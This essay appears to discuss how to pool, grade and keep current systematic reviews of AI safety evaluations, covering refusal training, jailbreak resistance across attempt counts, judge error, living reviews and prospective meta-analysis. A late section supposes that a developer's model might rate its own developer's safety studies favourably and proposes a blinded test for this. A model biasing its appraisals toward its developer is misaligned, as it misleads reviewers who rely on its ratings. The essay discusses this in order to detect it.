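Pooling safety tests can fail in a more basic way when labs allow different numbers of attempts per request. In an earlier example, a technique with the same effect on every attempt had a log odds ratio of −0.70 with one attempt, −0.98 with a hundred and −5.04 with a thousand. Suppose three labs each ran one of these tests, with enough prompts to make chance error negligible. The random-effects average would be −2.24, an 89% reduction in the odds that no lab observed. The model would also estimate τ, the standard deviation of the true effects, at about 2.4. A reader would wrongly think the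 technique worked far better in some labs than in others.

Such an average also depends on how many labs use each test. If nine of twelve equally weighted reports allowed one attempt and three allowed a hundred, the average would be −0.77. With the proportions reversed, it would be −0.91. The average in a living review could drift as labs changed which tests they used, even if the technique stayed the same.

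### Different effects or different measurements?

Brini and Leung's argument works when the true effect varies between settings, but not when the reports have different estimands, because "the effect" is then not a single kind of quantity across any wider range of studies.

| Difference between reports | What varies | Should reviewers average across it? |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The true effect | Yes, if they also show the spread |
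| Version of refusal training | The true effect | Yes, if the question is about refusal training in general |
| Number of attempts | The quantity measured | No, they should average each kind of test separately |
| Definition of harm | The quantity measured | No |
| Judge's error rates | The accuracy of the measurement | Only after correcting the errors or rescoring the answers |

Deeks and colleagues say that in practice reviewers often cannot tell these sources of variation apart, and that most heterogeneity probably comes from both. Safety reviewers have an advantage if labs share their outputs, because they can score the same answers again, whereas a medical reviewer can rarely go back and measure patients' pain on a different scale. If two labs' effects differ by 0.30, and the gap shrinks to 0.05 when one judge scores both sets of answers, then most of the gap came from the judges.

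### I², τ and the prediction interval

Reviewers often use I² to decide whether results vary too much to pool. One way to calculate it is:

I² = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here SE is the standard error of a typical report, and I² is the share of variation between results that comes from real differences rather than chance. I² does not measure how large those differences are, though Brini and Leung say researchers often read it that way.

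A prediction interval shows the size of the differences more directly. It estimates where the true effect would lie in a new setting similar to those already studied:

M ± t × √(τ² + SE(M)²)

M is the random-effects average, SE(M) is its standard error, and t is a multiplier that depends on the number of reports (2.20 for twelve). The table applies both formulas to the illustrative review with τ = 0.20, first with 220 prompts per report and then with ten times as many.

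| | 220 prompts | 2,200 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error of each report | 0.20 | 0.063 |
| τ | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| I² | 50% | 91% |
| 95% interval for the average | −0.41 to −0.09 | −0.37 to −0.13 |
| 95% prediction interval | −0.73 to 0.23 | −0.71 to 0.21 |

The technique's effect varies by the same amount in both columns, but I² rises from 50% to 91% because the larger tests have less chance error. A reviewer who refused to pool whenever I² exceeded 75% would reject the more informative set of reports.

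With 220 prompts, the interval for the average lies entirely below zero, so the technique helps on average. But the prediction interval includes zero, so in a new deployment the technique could have no benefit or even increase harm. If a model complied with 40% of harmful requests before the training, its rate afterwards could plausibly be anywhere from 24% to 46%. More prompts would hardly narrow this range. A developer would need to know why the technique works better on some models than on others, or test it on the model they plan to deploy.

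Prediction intervals assume that true effects follow a normal curve, and they can be far too wide or too narrow when there are few studies. Deeks and colleagues encourage using them with about five or more studies, while Brini and Leung generally want at least ten. The intervals also apply only if the new setting resembles the old ones, which is doubtful if the next model has a different design or faces a new kind of attack. If the reports used different judges, part of the interval's width reflects differences between judges, so the interval is a better prediction of the next lab's reported result than of the technique's actual effect.

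### A pooled estimate of AI persuasion

A pooled average can hide differences between results. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) compared how well language models and humans persuade people. It screened 112 records and included seven studies, with 17,422 participants and 12 effect sizes. The average difference was 0.02 standard deviations (Hedges' g, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.09), where positive values favour the models. I², the estimated share of variation between effect sizes that sampling error doesn't explain, was 76%.

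These figures suggest that models could be noticeably more persuasive than people in one setting and noticeably less persuasive in another. If the 12 results were equally precise, the published figures would imply a τ of about 0.11 and a prediction interval from about −0.23 to 0.27. This calculation is rough because the studies varied in size.

The two tests for publication bias gave conflicting results. Egger's test found a relationship between effect size and precision (p = 0.018), but trim-and-fill added no missing studies. Hölbling and colleagues conclude that the risk of publication bias is low. That seems too confident, because trim-and-fill can miss selective reporting and 12 results are barely enough for either test.

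Hölbling and colleagues also tried to explain the variation. The model, the type of conversation and the subject matter each had no significant effect alone, but together they appeared to explain 82% of the variance between studies. This analysis estimated six coefficients from only 12 results, and it made the GPT-3 family look more persuasive than the GPT-4 family. They warn that it may be overfitted, meaning that it may reflect chance features of these studies. The paper also counts seven single-message experiments in one place and eight in another, and with so little data, recoding one experiment could change the results a great deal.

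Pooling was defensible because every study compared a model with people, so the average has a recognisable meaning. But the outcomes were less alike, since one study recorded whether people taking a quiz went along with the persuader, while another measured how effective a message seemed. Converting both to standard deviations puts them in the same units, but they remain different outcomes.

### A review of 373 studies that did not pool

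In *EvalSafetyGap*, Buğra Alperen Ulurmak and Rifat Kurban decided against any pooled estimate. They argue that the benchmarks, judges and threat models (assumptions about what an attacker can do) differ too much across studies for an average to be meaningful. Their main search found 2,734 records, and they included 373 studies. These cover eight topics, including benchmark validity, jailbreaks, the internal workings of models, and governance.

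Ulurmak and Kurban gave each study a label of high, moderate or low confidence. High-confidence studies generally had peer-reviewed methods or detailed reporting. Moderate-confidence studies were useful but had limitations, such as being preprints or testing few models. Low-confidence studies served only as background. They describe the labels as aids to comparison, not formal grades of certainty.

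Their rules for recording results were stricter. They recorded each attack result with its target model, judge, number of attempts and the attacker's level of access if the study reported them, and otherwise kept only a narrower claim in words. They also assessed each claim separately, because a study can provide strong evidence that a technique worked on one model but weak evidence that it would work on others.

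Declining to pool all 373 studies was clearly right, because results for a jailbreak defence cannot be meaningfully averaged with results for a company's disclosure policy. But some smaller groups of studies might still have been suitable for pooling. For example, a narrower review might have found enough one-attempt tests of output filters to average.

*EvalSafetyGap* also falls short of Cochrane's standards. Ulurmak and Kurban offer the protocol only on request and leave independent screening by a second person to future updates. The confidence labels depend partly on peer review and good reporting, so a well-written study with a badly tuned baseline could be labeled high-confidence.

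Averaging different measures can hide a reversal, as in Ulurmak and Kurban's illustrative comparison of ten models. Their composite score averages resistance to one attack attempt, resistance to a hundred attempts, and four other measures. Claude Opus 4.5 scores higher than Llama 4 for one attempt (0.95 against 0.84) but lower for a hundred (0.37 against 0.52). The hundred-attempt comparison is uncertain, because the Llama figure is an estimate and only two of the ten models had a directly reported result. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting the measures separately and do not treat the composite as a ranking.

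### What to report instead of one average

About 32% of systematic reviews of health interventions do no meta-analysis, according to *Synthesis without meta-analysis (SWiM) in systematic reviews* (Campbell, McKenzie and colleagues, 2020). In many of these, the reviewers call their method "narrative synthesis" without explaining how they reached their conclusions. SWiM is a nine-item guideline for reporting reviews without meta-analysis. Under SWiM, reviewers state how they grouped the studies, what common measure they used, how they combined the results and why they gave some studies priority. They explain how they looked for reasons behind differences, judged certainty and displayed the data. They also state which studies support each finding and how their methods limit the conclusions. Campbell and colleagues stress that SWiM does not guide the choice of method.

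Each method answers a different question. The answers below use invented results for the illustrative review.

| Method | Question | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Separate averages | What is the average effect in each kind of test? | −0.20 in eight one-attempt reports and −0.35 in four hundred-attempt reports |
| Median and range | How widely do the observed effects vary? | Median −0.24, range −0.65 to 0.15 |
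| Combined p-values | Is there an effect in at least one report? | Yes, but a single strong report could be responsible |
| Direction of effect | Is there any evidence of an effect? | Ten of twelve reports favour the technique |
| Bounds | What could the true effect be under stated assumptions? | See the calculation below |

Separate averages keep the most information. If the reports in each group differed only by chance, the 95% intervals would run from −0.34 to −0.06 for one attempt and from −0.55 to −0.15 for a hundred attempts. A developer who blocks users after one harmful request can use the one-attempt average, and one who expects persistent attackers can use the hundred-attempt average. The overall average of −0.25 describes neither situation. Reviewers can also show all twelve results on a forest plot, which shows each estimate with its interval, and leave out the diamond that normally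 marks the average.

To make a direction-of-effect table, a reviewer needs to know only whether each report found less harm or more. If the technique did nothing and the reports were independent, ten or more of twelve would favour it about 2% of the time. But the count ignores the size of the effect, so a 1% reduction counts as much as a 50% one. Undisclosed runs also distort it very easily. If every lab reported the best of ten independent runs of a useless technique, 1,023 in 1,024 reports would favour it, and the table would almost certainly show twelve successes out of twelve.

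McKenzie and Brennan reject a common variant of vote counting that counts only statistically significant results. In the illustrative review, a real effect of −0.25 would be significant in only about three of the twelve reports, so a reader might wrongly conclude that the technique had failed in the other nine. They also warn that a reviewer who declines to synthesise the results, but then writes that "most studies found" a benefit, has accidentally synthesised them by counting votes.

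Bounds are useful when reviewers can't correct a measurement but can limit how wrong it might be. In the 220-prompt test, reported harmful compliance fell from 40% to 34%. Suppose the judge catches 90% of harmful answers from both versions of the model and wrongly flags between 5% and 15% of harmless ones. If its false positive rate is the same for both versions, the log odds ratio lies between −0.38 and −0.30. If the rate can differ between them, the range widens to −0.72 to 0.04, before allowing for chance. A small sample of human labels for each version could narrow that range considerably, so collecting one is a sensible next step for the lab.

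### How certain is the evidence?

Reviewers should rate the certainty of the evidence whether or not they pool it. Cochrane uses GRADE, which rates certainty as high, moderate, low or very low. Reviewers rate each outcome separately, as Schünemann, Higgins and colleagues (2024) explain in *Completing 'Summary of findings' tables and grading the certainty of the evidence*. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high and drops one or more levels for serious problems in any of five areas: risk of bias, inconsistency, indirectness, imprecision and publication bias. Indirectness means the studies measured something other than what the reader needs to know. Cochrane prefers two people to rate the evidence independently and then agree on any reductions.

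One of their examples is a review of compression stockings on long flights. Stockings reduced swelling by an average of 4.7 points on a ten-point scale, with a narrow interval of 4.5 to 4.9. The reviewers still rated the certainty as low, because nobody had validated the scale and the people measuring the swelling knew who had worn stockings. A safety result from thousands of prompts scored by an unchecked judge could have an equally narrow interval and still deserve a low certainty rating.

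Suppose the illustrative review starts with a grade of high because each lab gave the same prompts to both versions of its model. The problems below come from the earlier worked examples.

| Area | Problem | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Half the reports have a higher risk, and the others average only −0.15 | Down one |
| Inconsistency | The prediction interval includes an increase in harm | Down one |
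| Indirectness | Benchmark prompts stand in for real misuse | Down one |
| Imprecision | The interval includes zero if the reports' errors have a correlation of 0.5 | Down one |
| Publication bias | Six independent undisclosed runs per report could explain the average | Down one |

The final rating is very low, because three reductions are enough to reach that level. Reviewers therefore have very little confidence in the estimate of −0.25, but this does not mean the technique fails. If the labs had run sound tests, used separate sets of prompts and registered every run, only inconsistency and indirectness would remain, and the rating would rise to low. It would reach moderate only if reviewers could also explain why the effect varies between models or find evidence from real use.

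GRADE has no separate domain for shared benchmarks and judges, so the table counts correlated chance errors as imprecision. Reviewers should explain such choices, or they may lower the rating twice for the same problem.

A review should rate the certainty of evidence about refusals of harmless requests separately. Schünemann and colleagues describe a review of probiotics for children in which only 11 of 16 trials reported side effects. The reviewers rated the certainty of that evidence as low, partly because they took the missing data as a sign of selective reporting. If only five of the twelve safety reports gave figures for harmless requests, reviewers should be equally cautious about saying that the technique doesn't make models refuse more of them.

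### A rule for deciding whether to pool

1. Write the sentence that the average would complete, such as "Across chat models, refusal training changes the odds of complying with a harmful request on one attempt by...". Exclude any report that does not fit, or write a separate sentence for it.
2. Check that the remaining reports use the same definition of harm and comparable baselines, and that their judges are accurate enough on both versions of the model. If the differences can't be corrected, use a table or bounds.
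3. Pool only if the group meets the minimum in the protocol, which for the example review is five results from three labs.
4. Leave out the average if bias or undisclosed runs could plausibly account for the whole effect. Show the individual results, with the most trustworthy first.
5. Do not reject a group because I² is high. Publish the prediction interval and the certainty rating beside the average, and if some results show clear benefit and others clear harm, report them separately.

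## Can such a review stay current as models are replaced?

A pooled average can pass all these checks and still describe models that few people use any more. A living review is supposed to prevent this by adding new results as they appear. In medicine, many teams that promised to do this fell behind, even though most were studying treatments that change more slowly than AI models.

### Cochrane's rules

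Cochrane (2019) treats "living" as a way of updating a review, so a review can enter living mode and later leave it. For living mode, it requires that the question be a priority for decision-makers, that the existing evidence leave important uncertainty, and that new studies be likely to appear and affect the conclusions.

A review of refusal training would probably meet the first two. The third is less certain, because even a steady flow of new reports would add little information if they used the same benchmark and base model as the earlier ones.

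The team first publishes an ordinary review as a baseline. It then searches the main databases and trial registers every month and screens the results before the next search. Cochrane lets teams check other sources, such as conference proceedings, less often. A safety review should probably search company websites monthly too, since system cards may appear nowhere else.

| What the monthly search finds | What the team does |
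|---|---|
| Nothing new | Publishes the date of the search |
| New evidence that is unlikely to change the conclusions | Tells readers how many studies are waiting, and adds them later |
| New evidence that is likely to change the conclusions | Tells readers that an update is coming, revises the whole review, and keeps searching meanwhile |

A team that expects a lot of new evidence can instead update on a fixed schedule, such as every four months. Either way, the team has to state its rule in the protocol in advance. Cochrane suggests possible triggers for an update, including a change in a main result, a change in the certainty rating or a new serious harm, but it acknowledges that nobody has established numerical thresholds.

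Updating a review only when its average changes could be too slow for AI. Suppose the team behind the illustrative review promised to update it whenever its average of −0.25 moved by 0.10. If the technique stopped working on new models, the average would reach −0.15 only after eight new reports averaging zero. A better rule would also require an update when the first results for a new generation of models arrive.

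Cochrane wants teams to consider once a year whether to end living mode. Reasons to end it include that the evidence has become reasonably certain, that new research has stopped, or that a better treatment has replaced the one under review. The team then makes a final update and tells readers when and why the review stopped being living. No Cochrane team had ended living mode when Cochrane published this guidance. Cochrane has since added its first chapter on living reviews to its handbook.

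### What happened during COVID-19

Cochrane rarely updated its living reviews of COVID-19, even though the pandemic seemed an ideal case for them, with urgent questions and constant new trials. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined all 25. By June 2023, 13 had received no updates, eight had received one, and only four had received more than one. Turner and McDonald helped to write Cochrane's guidance on living reviews and say they support the method, which makes their criticism more credible.

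The researchers compared the studies included in 16 reviews of treatment or prevention, all still officially living, with a separate list of trials. They found 241 trials that seemed eligible. The reviews had already dealt with 118 and listed four as awaiting assessment, but 119 were missing. Of these, 69 had come out after the latest version of the review, and 48 of the other 50 came out while a finished version was awaiting publication or at about that time.

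The median time from search to publication was 152 days. Reviewers had promised to update six of the reviews every four to six months, but kept to the schedule for only one. 20 of the 25 reviews still carried the label "living", and only one of those let readers see studies found since publication. De Silva and colleagues use the term "zombie" for reviews that are living in name only.

A review that is missing trials can still have the right conclusions, and the review authors interviewed generally thought theirs were still current. But of the 12 reviews that were updated, six reported changed conclusions, two reported the same ones, and four did not explain whether anything had changed. Readers of a review without updates could not know whether an update would have changed its conclusions.

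Six authors who had worked on 14 of the reviews explained what went wrong. Funding ended, and clinicians went back to their normal work. Screening took a lot of time, especially for diagnostic tests, where poor studies multiplied faster than good ones. One team retired its review because new studies repeated earlier work without improving the answer. Authors also complained about slow editing. Of 19 versions submitted before October 2021, Cochrane published 18 within three months. None of the 13 submitted later came out that quickly.

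The problem also affects living reviews outside Cochrane and on topics other than COVID-19. *Scope, Prospects, and Limitations of Living Systematic Reviews in Medical Literature* (Natarajan, Harshini and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey of 76 living reviews, which had a median of two versions each. Among those with a planned schedule, 42% had gone more than three times the planned interval without an update. None had published a retirement notice.

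But living reviews can be updated frequently. Natarajan and colleagues also describe the Pan American Health Organization's living review of COVID-19 treatments, which began in April 2020 with 44 studies of 18 treatments. After 48 updates, it covered 924 randomised trials of 305 treatments.

A delay of 152 days would be more damaging in AI safety. Suppose a model stays in wide use for nine months, a lab publishes a test of it two months after release, and the next monthly search finds the report 15 days later. If the review then takes 152 days to appear, readers will have the result for only about the last seven weeks of the model's use.

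### Why frequent updates produce false positives

If a technique has no effect, a single sound test at the usual 5% level has a 5% chance of showing one anyway. A living review tests the average again at every update, so keeping it current raises the chance of at least one false positive.

Suppose reviewers recalculate a fixed-effect average after every new report, and the reports are independent and equally precise. The table gives the chance that the average for a technique with no effect will have been statistically significant at least once.

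| Number of updates | Chance of at least one false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 12 | 21% |
| 50 | 32% |

Twelve separate tests on new data would give at least one false positive 46% of the time. The figure here is lower because each average includes all the earlier reports, so consecutive averages are similar. The chance of a false positive still rises for as long as the review continues.

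*Living systematic reviews* (Simmonds, Salanti and colleagues, 2017) points out that heterogeneity, the real variation between studies, is hard to estimate from a few early studies. If reviewers underestimate it, their interval will be too narrow, and early updates will be even more likely to give a false positive.

### Stricter thresholds for early results

Researchers who check a clinical trial's results before it ends face the same problem, which statisticians solved by requiring stronger evidence at the early checks. Trial sequential analysis applies this idea to meta-analysis. Reviewers choose the smallest effect that would matter and calculate how much data a single large trial would need to detect it. Until the review has that much data, a result must pass a stricter threshold than usual.

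The illustrative review would need about seven independent reports to have a 90% chance of detecting a log odds ratio of −0.25 if the true effect were the same everywhere, and about 14 if true effects had a standard deviation of 0.20. It would need about 42 to have the same chance of detecting a log odds ratio of −0.10 if the true effect were the same everywhere.

Simmonds and colleagues compare four methods on 23 trials of a treatment for bleeding stomach ulcers. With a conventional analysis, the benefit was statistically significant after four trials. Trial sequential analysis reached its threshold and its required sample size after ten, and a related method, sequential meta-analysis, did so after 11. The other two methods needed 16 or 17. All 23 trials together suggested that the treatment halved the risk, so in this case waiting for any of the four methods would have delayed the correct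 conclusion.

These methods also need some plan for how much data or how many updates there will be. The ulcer reviewers could look back at a finished set of trials, but people running a living review often don't know when it will end.

### Evidence that reviewers can check at any time

An e-value is a measure of evidence that stays valid no matter how often reviewers check it or when they stop. It works like a bet against the claim that the technique has no effect. The reviewers start with $1 and stake all the money they have on each new report, at odds that would be fair if the claim were true. In that case, they would have $1 on average, however long they played, so their chance of ever reaching $20 would be at most 1 in 20, or 5%.

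One simple version multiplies together a factor for each report:

factor = exp[(δ × Y − δ²/2) / SE²]

Y is the report's log odds ratio, SE is its standard error, and δ is an effect that the reviewers choose before seeing the results. If they choose −0.20 and the standard error is 0.20, a report that finds a log odds ratio of −0.25 multiplies the e-value by 2.1, and one that finds zero multiplies it by 0.61.

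The next table shows three methods applied to the illustrative review, assuming its reports arrived three at a time and each group averaged −0.25. The z-score is the size of the average divided by its standard error. The O'Brien–Fleming threshold, set here for four checks, is common in trials with planned early checks.

| Reports so far | z-score | Usual threshold | O'Brien–Fleming threshold | e-value (threshold 20) |
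|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.17 | 1.96 | 4.05 | 9.5 |
| 6 | 3.06 | 1.96 | 2.86 | 90 |
| 9 | 3.75 | 1.96 | 2.34 | 850 |
| 12 | 4.33 | 1.96 | 2.02 | 8,100 |

An ordinary analysis would show an effect at the first update, but both corrected methods would not show one until the second. If the reviewers had checked the e-value after every report, it would have just passed 20 at the fourth report.

ALL-IN meta-analysis, short for "Anytime Live and Leading Interim", uses e-values while trials are still running. The trials continuously send their data to a central team, and the combined result can show that they should stop recruiting. Seidler and colleagues say that researchers have fully implemented it only once, for six trials of vaccinating healthcare workers during the COVID-19 pandemic. They warn that it needs complex infrastructure and that allowing analysis at any time can reduce statistical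 power, so a study may need more participants to detect a real effect. The simple calculation above needs only published effects and standard errors, so a living review could use it without access to each lab's data.

Neither correction deals with the problems described in earlier sections. The e-value's guarantee fails if reports share chance errors. Two reports on a useless technique might have errors with a correlation of 0.5. If the first finds −0.25, the second will multiply the e-value by 1.65 on average, compared with 1 if the errors were independent. Selective publication is a worse problem. If each lab published only the best of ten independent runs of a useless technique, the typical report would find −0.31, and three such reports would take the e-value past 20.

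### Should a living review correct its main result?

Cochrane tells authors not to base their main analyses or conclusions on sequential methods. Slides from the University of Glasgow list several arguments for this position. A meta-analysis should summarise the current evidence, regardless of earlier or later versions. It should estimate the size of an effect and its uncertainty instead of testing whether the effect is exactly zero. Adjusting for repeated tests would also make reviewers miss more real effects.

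Simmonds and colleagues accept ordinary methods when a review only summarises the evidence, but advise more caution when people will use it to make decisions. For example, a company might promise to adopt a safeguard as soon as the review finds a significant benefit. It would then be acting on the first favourable result among many, so it would need protection against a result that was due to chance.

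Stricter thresholds do not make an early estimate accurate. After three reports, the pooled standard error is 0.115, so the average must be at least 0.23 below zero to pass the usual threshold. If the true effect is −0.10, any average that passes will exaggerate it more than twofold. Far fewer results would pass the O'Brien–Fleming threshold by chance, but the average would have to be at least 0.47 below zero. A living safety review could therefore publish the ordinary estimate and interval as its main result, and add an e-value if someone plans to act on a fixed rule.

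### Does an effect on an old model predict a new one?

These corrections assume that all the reports concern the same question. In AI, newer reports increasingly describe different models, and companies may have withdrawn the old ones. Medicine had a similar problem with COVID-19. Natarajan and colleagues note that the benefit of some treatments, especially antibodies designed to neutralise the virus, changed as new variants appeared. More trials against an old variant would have made the average more precise but no more useful.

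A result from an old AI model might not carry over to a new one. The new model's developer may already have included the technique in its standard training, so applying it again would add little. Attackers may also have learned to bypass the technique. A filter outside the model might carry over better than refusal training because it does not depend on the model's weights. But a new model could still phrase harmful answers in ways that the filter misses. Nobody seems to have measured systematically how well a safety technique's effect on old models predicts its effect on new ones.

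Even if the odds ratio stays the same, the practical benefit can shrink. A technique with a log odds ratio of −0.25 cuts harmful compliance from 40% to about 34%, which prevents roughly 58 harmful answers per 1,000 harmful requests. If a newer model complies with only 2% of them, a technique with the same odds ratio prevents about four per 1,000. A review should therefore publish the current baseline rate beside its average effect.

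### Model generation as an explanation

Reviewers can use meta-regression, which fits a line through the results, to test whether effects change over time. Suppose the twelve illustrative reports cover four generations of models, with three reports on each. The average effects, from the oldest generation to the newest, are −0.40, −0.30, −0.20 and −0.10. The line rises by 0.10 per generation, with a 95% interval from about 0.00 to 0.20, so the technique seems to be losing its effect.

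If the trend continued, the effect on the next generation of models would be zero, but the interval for that forecast runs from −0.28 to 0.28, so the reviewers could not tell a developer whether the technique would help, harm or make no difference. The overall average of −0.25, with its much narrower interval, would give a false impression of certainty.

The trend might come from changes in the judges, prompts, attacks or testing labs over the same period rather than from the models themselves. Cochrane warns that a link between a treatment's effect and the year of publication is seldom informative by itself, though it can prompt reviewers to look for what else changed over time. Comparisons between groups of studies are observational, even if each study was a well-run experiment. Reviewers should therefore define a model generation in the protocol and explain why they expect it to matter.

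A review could use each model's baseline rate of harmful answers instead of its generation. That rate directly measures how much protection the model already has, but it is also part of the effect estimate, so chance alone can make a technique look more effective on less safe models. In the 220-prompt test, the plain model gave 88 harmful answers and the protected one gave 75, for a log odds ratio of −0.25. If the plain model had happened to give 99, the log odds ratio would have been −0.46, and if it had given 77, −0.04. Cochrane recommends specialised methods that correct for this.

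A direct comparison would be more reliable. Before an old model is retired, a lab could apply the same technique to it and to a new model, using the same prompts and judge. Differences between labs could not then explain the result. If several labs found the same change, reviewers would have much better evidence than a trend fitted to unrelated reports.

### How much should old evidence count?

Reviewers could average all model generations equally, use only the newest, or give older results less weight. The last option requires an assumption about how quickly the true effect changes. Suppose it rises or falls at random between generations, with a standard deviation of 0.10 per step. The best estimate of the effect in the newest generation then gives 57% of the weight to that generation's results, and 25%, 11% and 7% to those from the three older ones.

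| Method | Estimate for the newest generation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Average all four generations equally | −0.25 | −0.36 to −0.14 |
| Discount older generations | −0.17 | −0.34 to 0.00 |
| Use only the newest generation | −0.10 | −0.33 to 0.13 |

Discounting the old reports keeps some of the precision they add without treating them as current. For an unreleased model, the same assumption gives an interval from −0.43 to 0.09, because the effect could change again.

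The answer depends heavily on the assumed rate of change. If the standard deviation were 0.30, the newest generation would get 88% of the weight. Four generations are too few to estimate the rate well, so reviewers would have to choose it partly by judgement. This is like choosing a prior in Bayesian statistics, a statement of what one believes before seeing the data. Cochrane advises analysts who use priors to check how much their results depend on the choice. A safety review could fix two or three rates in its protocol and publish the result for each.

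### Rules for withdrawn models and old reviews

Cochrane requires a living review's protocol to say whether and how authors will keep information about treatments that are no longer licensed. A safety review needs a similar rule from the beginning. Deleting every result for a withdrawn model would make it impossible to see a decline, but leaving the results in the main average would hide it. The protocol for the illustrative review could add these rules:

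| Event | Action |
|---|---|
| A company withdraws a model | Keep its results, mark them as historical, and discount them at the rate in the protocol |
| The first eligible results appear for a new generation | Publish them separately within a month, even if there are too few to pool |
| No report covers a model still in use | Replace the current average with a historical one and say so in the title |
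| The judge changes | Rescore the stored answers with the new judge, or analyse the two sets separately |
| The team misses two monthly searches | Remove the label "living" automatically |
| No eligible report appears for a year | Make a final update and retire the review |

The time limits are judgement calls. The automatic loss of the label matters because a team that runs out of money or interest may not announce that it has stopped.

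The rule about judges is necessary because companies also withdraw the models used as judges. If a stricter judge scores the new reports than scored the old ones, the change of judge could look like a change in the technique's effect. Medical reviewers had a comparable problem when a living review of psoriasis treatments switched to a new version of its risk-of-bias tool. According to Natarajan and colleagues, the switch alone moved 45% of the trials assessed for the main measure of skin improvement to a different risk category, and 60% of those assessed for serious side effects.

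### How much can automation help?

Workloads vary widely. Natarajan and colleagues cite an evaluation of early living reviews in which teams screened between 3 and 300 records a month, and authors spent between five minutes and 32 hours. Automation would save a great deal of work for teams at the high end of these ranges.

They also summarise a review of 24 studies that used 34 AI tools in living evidence work. On average, the tools found 96% of the items they were meant to find. Precision, the share of selected items that were correct, ranged from 0.2% to 100%. At 0.2%, a tool selects 500 records for every relevant one. The studies covered different tasks and topics, so the averages do not predict how a tool would perform on safety reports.

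In one experiment on extracting data, GPT-4-turbo and Claude 3 Opus gave the same answer for 87% of items, and 94% of those shared answers were correct. When the models disagreed, each criticised the other's answer, which raised accuracy on those items to 76%. These figures imply that about 92% of all the answers were right, and that more than 60% of the errors were in answers on which the models agreed. A person who checked only the disagreements would therefore have missed most of the errors. Both models are now old, and current ones probably make fewer mistakes, but agreement would still be weak evidence that an answer is correct if the models tend to make the same mistakes.

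A single extraction error can matter more than a tool's overall accuracy suggests. If a tool recorded one of the twelve illustrative results as 0.25 instead of −0.25, the average would move from −0.25 to −0.21. If it recorded one standard error as 0.02 instead of 0.20, that report would get 90% of the weight in a fixed-effect average. With twelve reports, people can quickly check every effect size and standard error that enters the average, and they should do so even if they only sample the other extracted data.

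Screening with AI looks more promising. One set of GPT-4o prompts selected every study that human reviewers eventually included, and in simulations it reduced the screening work by 65% to 85%. With the screening platform LitQuest, people had to check an average of 36% of records across seven reviews. Missed reports are still hard to notice, so the team running a living review should regularly check a random sample of the records its software rejects.

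Cochrane's worst delays came after the authors had finished their work, so faster screening would not have solved them. Ten of the 13 versions submitted after October 2021 took another six months to a year to publish. Only one of the 34 tools in the survey helped with publishing updates. De Silva and colleagues point to simpler remedies, such as a public spreadsheet of newly found studies, a website for the review, or short alerts about whether the conclusions have changed. A safety review could publish its results table this way within days of a search and leave the full text for scheduled updates.

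Automation could also help reviewers find studies before the studies are finished. Seidler and colleagues suggest that AI might search for planned studies and connect researchers with similar plans. They caution that reviewers also need to consider the bias and lack of transparency that AI could introduce.

### Should a model appraise its own developer's studies?

Using a company's model to rate the company's own research creates the conflict of interest described earlier. The model's ratings might favour its developer because of the model's training, or because they reflect the developer's idea of good behaviour.

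Reviewers can test for favouritism towards a name by giving the model 200 reports twice, once with its own developer named as the author and once with a competitor, changing nothing else. Suppose 24 reports are rated better under the developer's name, 10 are rated better under the competitor's, and the rest are unchanged. A gap that large in either direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time, so the reviewers should stop using that model for ratings, or at least hide the names.

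Hiding names would not fully solve the problem, because the model could still recognise its developer from the technique, the writing style or the systems under test. The experiment would also miss any bias that comes from the model and its developer sharing a standard of good behaviour, since that would affect the rating whichever name was on the report. Human raters would have to rate a sample of the studies before seeing the model's ratings, then compare the model's errors on its developer's studies with its errors on everyone else's.

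A model may favor its own developer's studies, so it should only find relevant passages in them. A model from another company could suggest the ratings, but it might be biased against a competitor, so people with no financial interest in either company should decide. They would also need to repeat the checks whenever the reviewing model changed. If a new model rated studies more strictly than its predecessor, the quality of safety research would appear to have fallen. Reviewers could detect the difference by having both models rate the same set of old reports before the old model was withdrawn.

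## Is it better to plan the studies together than to pool them afterwards?

A living review can combine only the studies that labs have chosen to run and publish. Several labs could instead agree, before any of them has results, to test a technique in the same way. Medical researchers call this a prospective meta-analysis, and Cochrane updated its handbook chapter on the method in November 2026.

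### How a prospective meta-analysis works

Seidler and colleagues define a prospective meta-analysis as one in which reviewers find and select the studies before anyone knows the relevant results. The reviewers search trial registers for planned or unfinished studies and invite the researchers running them to join. Together they write a protocol that fixes the outcomes, how to define and measure them, and when to run the analysis. Each team keeps control of its own trial and can measure other things, as long as it collects the agreed data.

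Reviewers may ask for a record of every patient or only for summary results in an agreed format. Patient records let them check the data and study whether the treatment works better for some people than others. Summaries are quicker to collect, so the World Health Organization used them in its four prospective meta-analyses of COVID-19 treatments.

### Oxygen for preterm infants

Infants born before 28 weeks often need extra oxygen, but too much can blind them and too little can kill them. In the 1950s, doctors restricted oxygen to prevent blindness, and by one estimate 16 infants died for each one whose sight was saved. *NeOProM* (Askie, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 2011) explains that doctors still did not know the best level half a century later. Detecting a difference of four percentage points in death or major disability would take more than 5,000 infants. The Australian trial planned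 to recruit about 1,200, enough to rule out a difference of eight points but not four.

Researchers running five trials in different countries therefore agreed to use similar designs and combine their patient records. They compared two targets for infants' blood oxygen saturation, 85–89% and 91–95%. They altered the monitors to read three points too high or too low, so that staff aimed for the same displayed range for every infant and nobody knew which target each one had.

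Askie, Darlow and colleagues (2018), in *Association Between Oxygen Saturation Targeting and Death or Disability*, report the results for 4,965 infants:

| Outcome | Lower target | Higher target |
|---|---|---|
| Death or major disability (primary outcome) | 53.5% | 51.6% |
| Death | 19.9% | 17.1% |
| Treatment for eye disease | 10.9% | 14.9% |
| Severe bowel disease | 9.2% | 6.9% |

The difference in the primary outcome was 1.7 points after adjustment, with a 95% interval from −1.3 to 4.6, so even with five trials the researchers could not rule out the four-point increase they were looking for. The interval for deaths, 0.6 to 5.0 points, excluded zero. Death was one of 16 secondary outcomes, and the researchers did not correct for testing so many, but a doctor would find this result hard to ignore. A joint study of a safety technique should likewise report harmful compliance and refusals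 of harmless requests separately.

The trials still differed, even though they were planned together. When the agreed disability test was unavailable, some teams used other tests or a parent's report. The detailed analysis plan came only in September 2015, before the teams shared their patient records but after some trials had published results.

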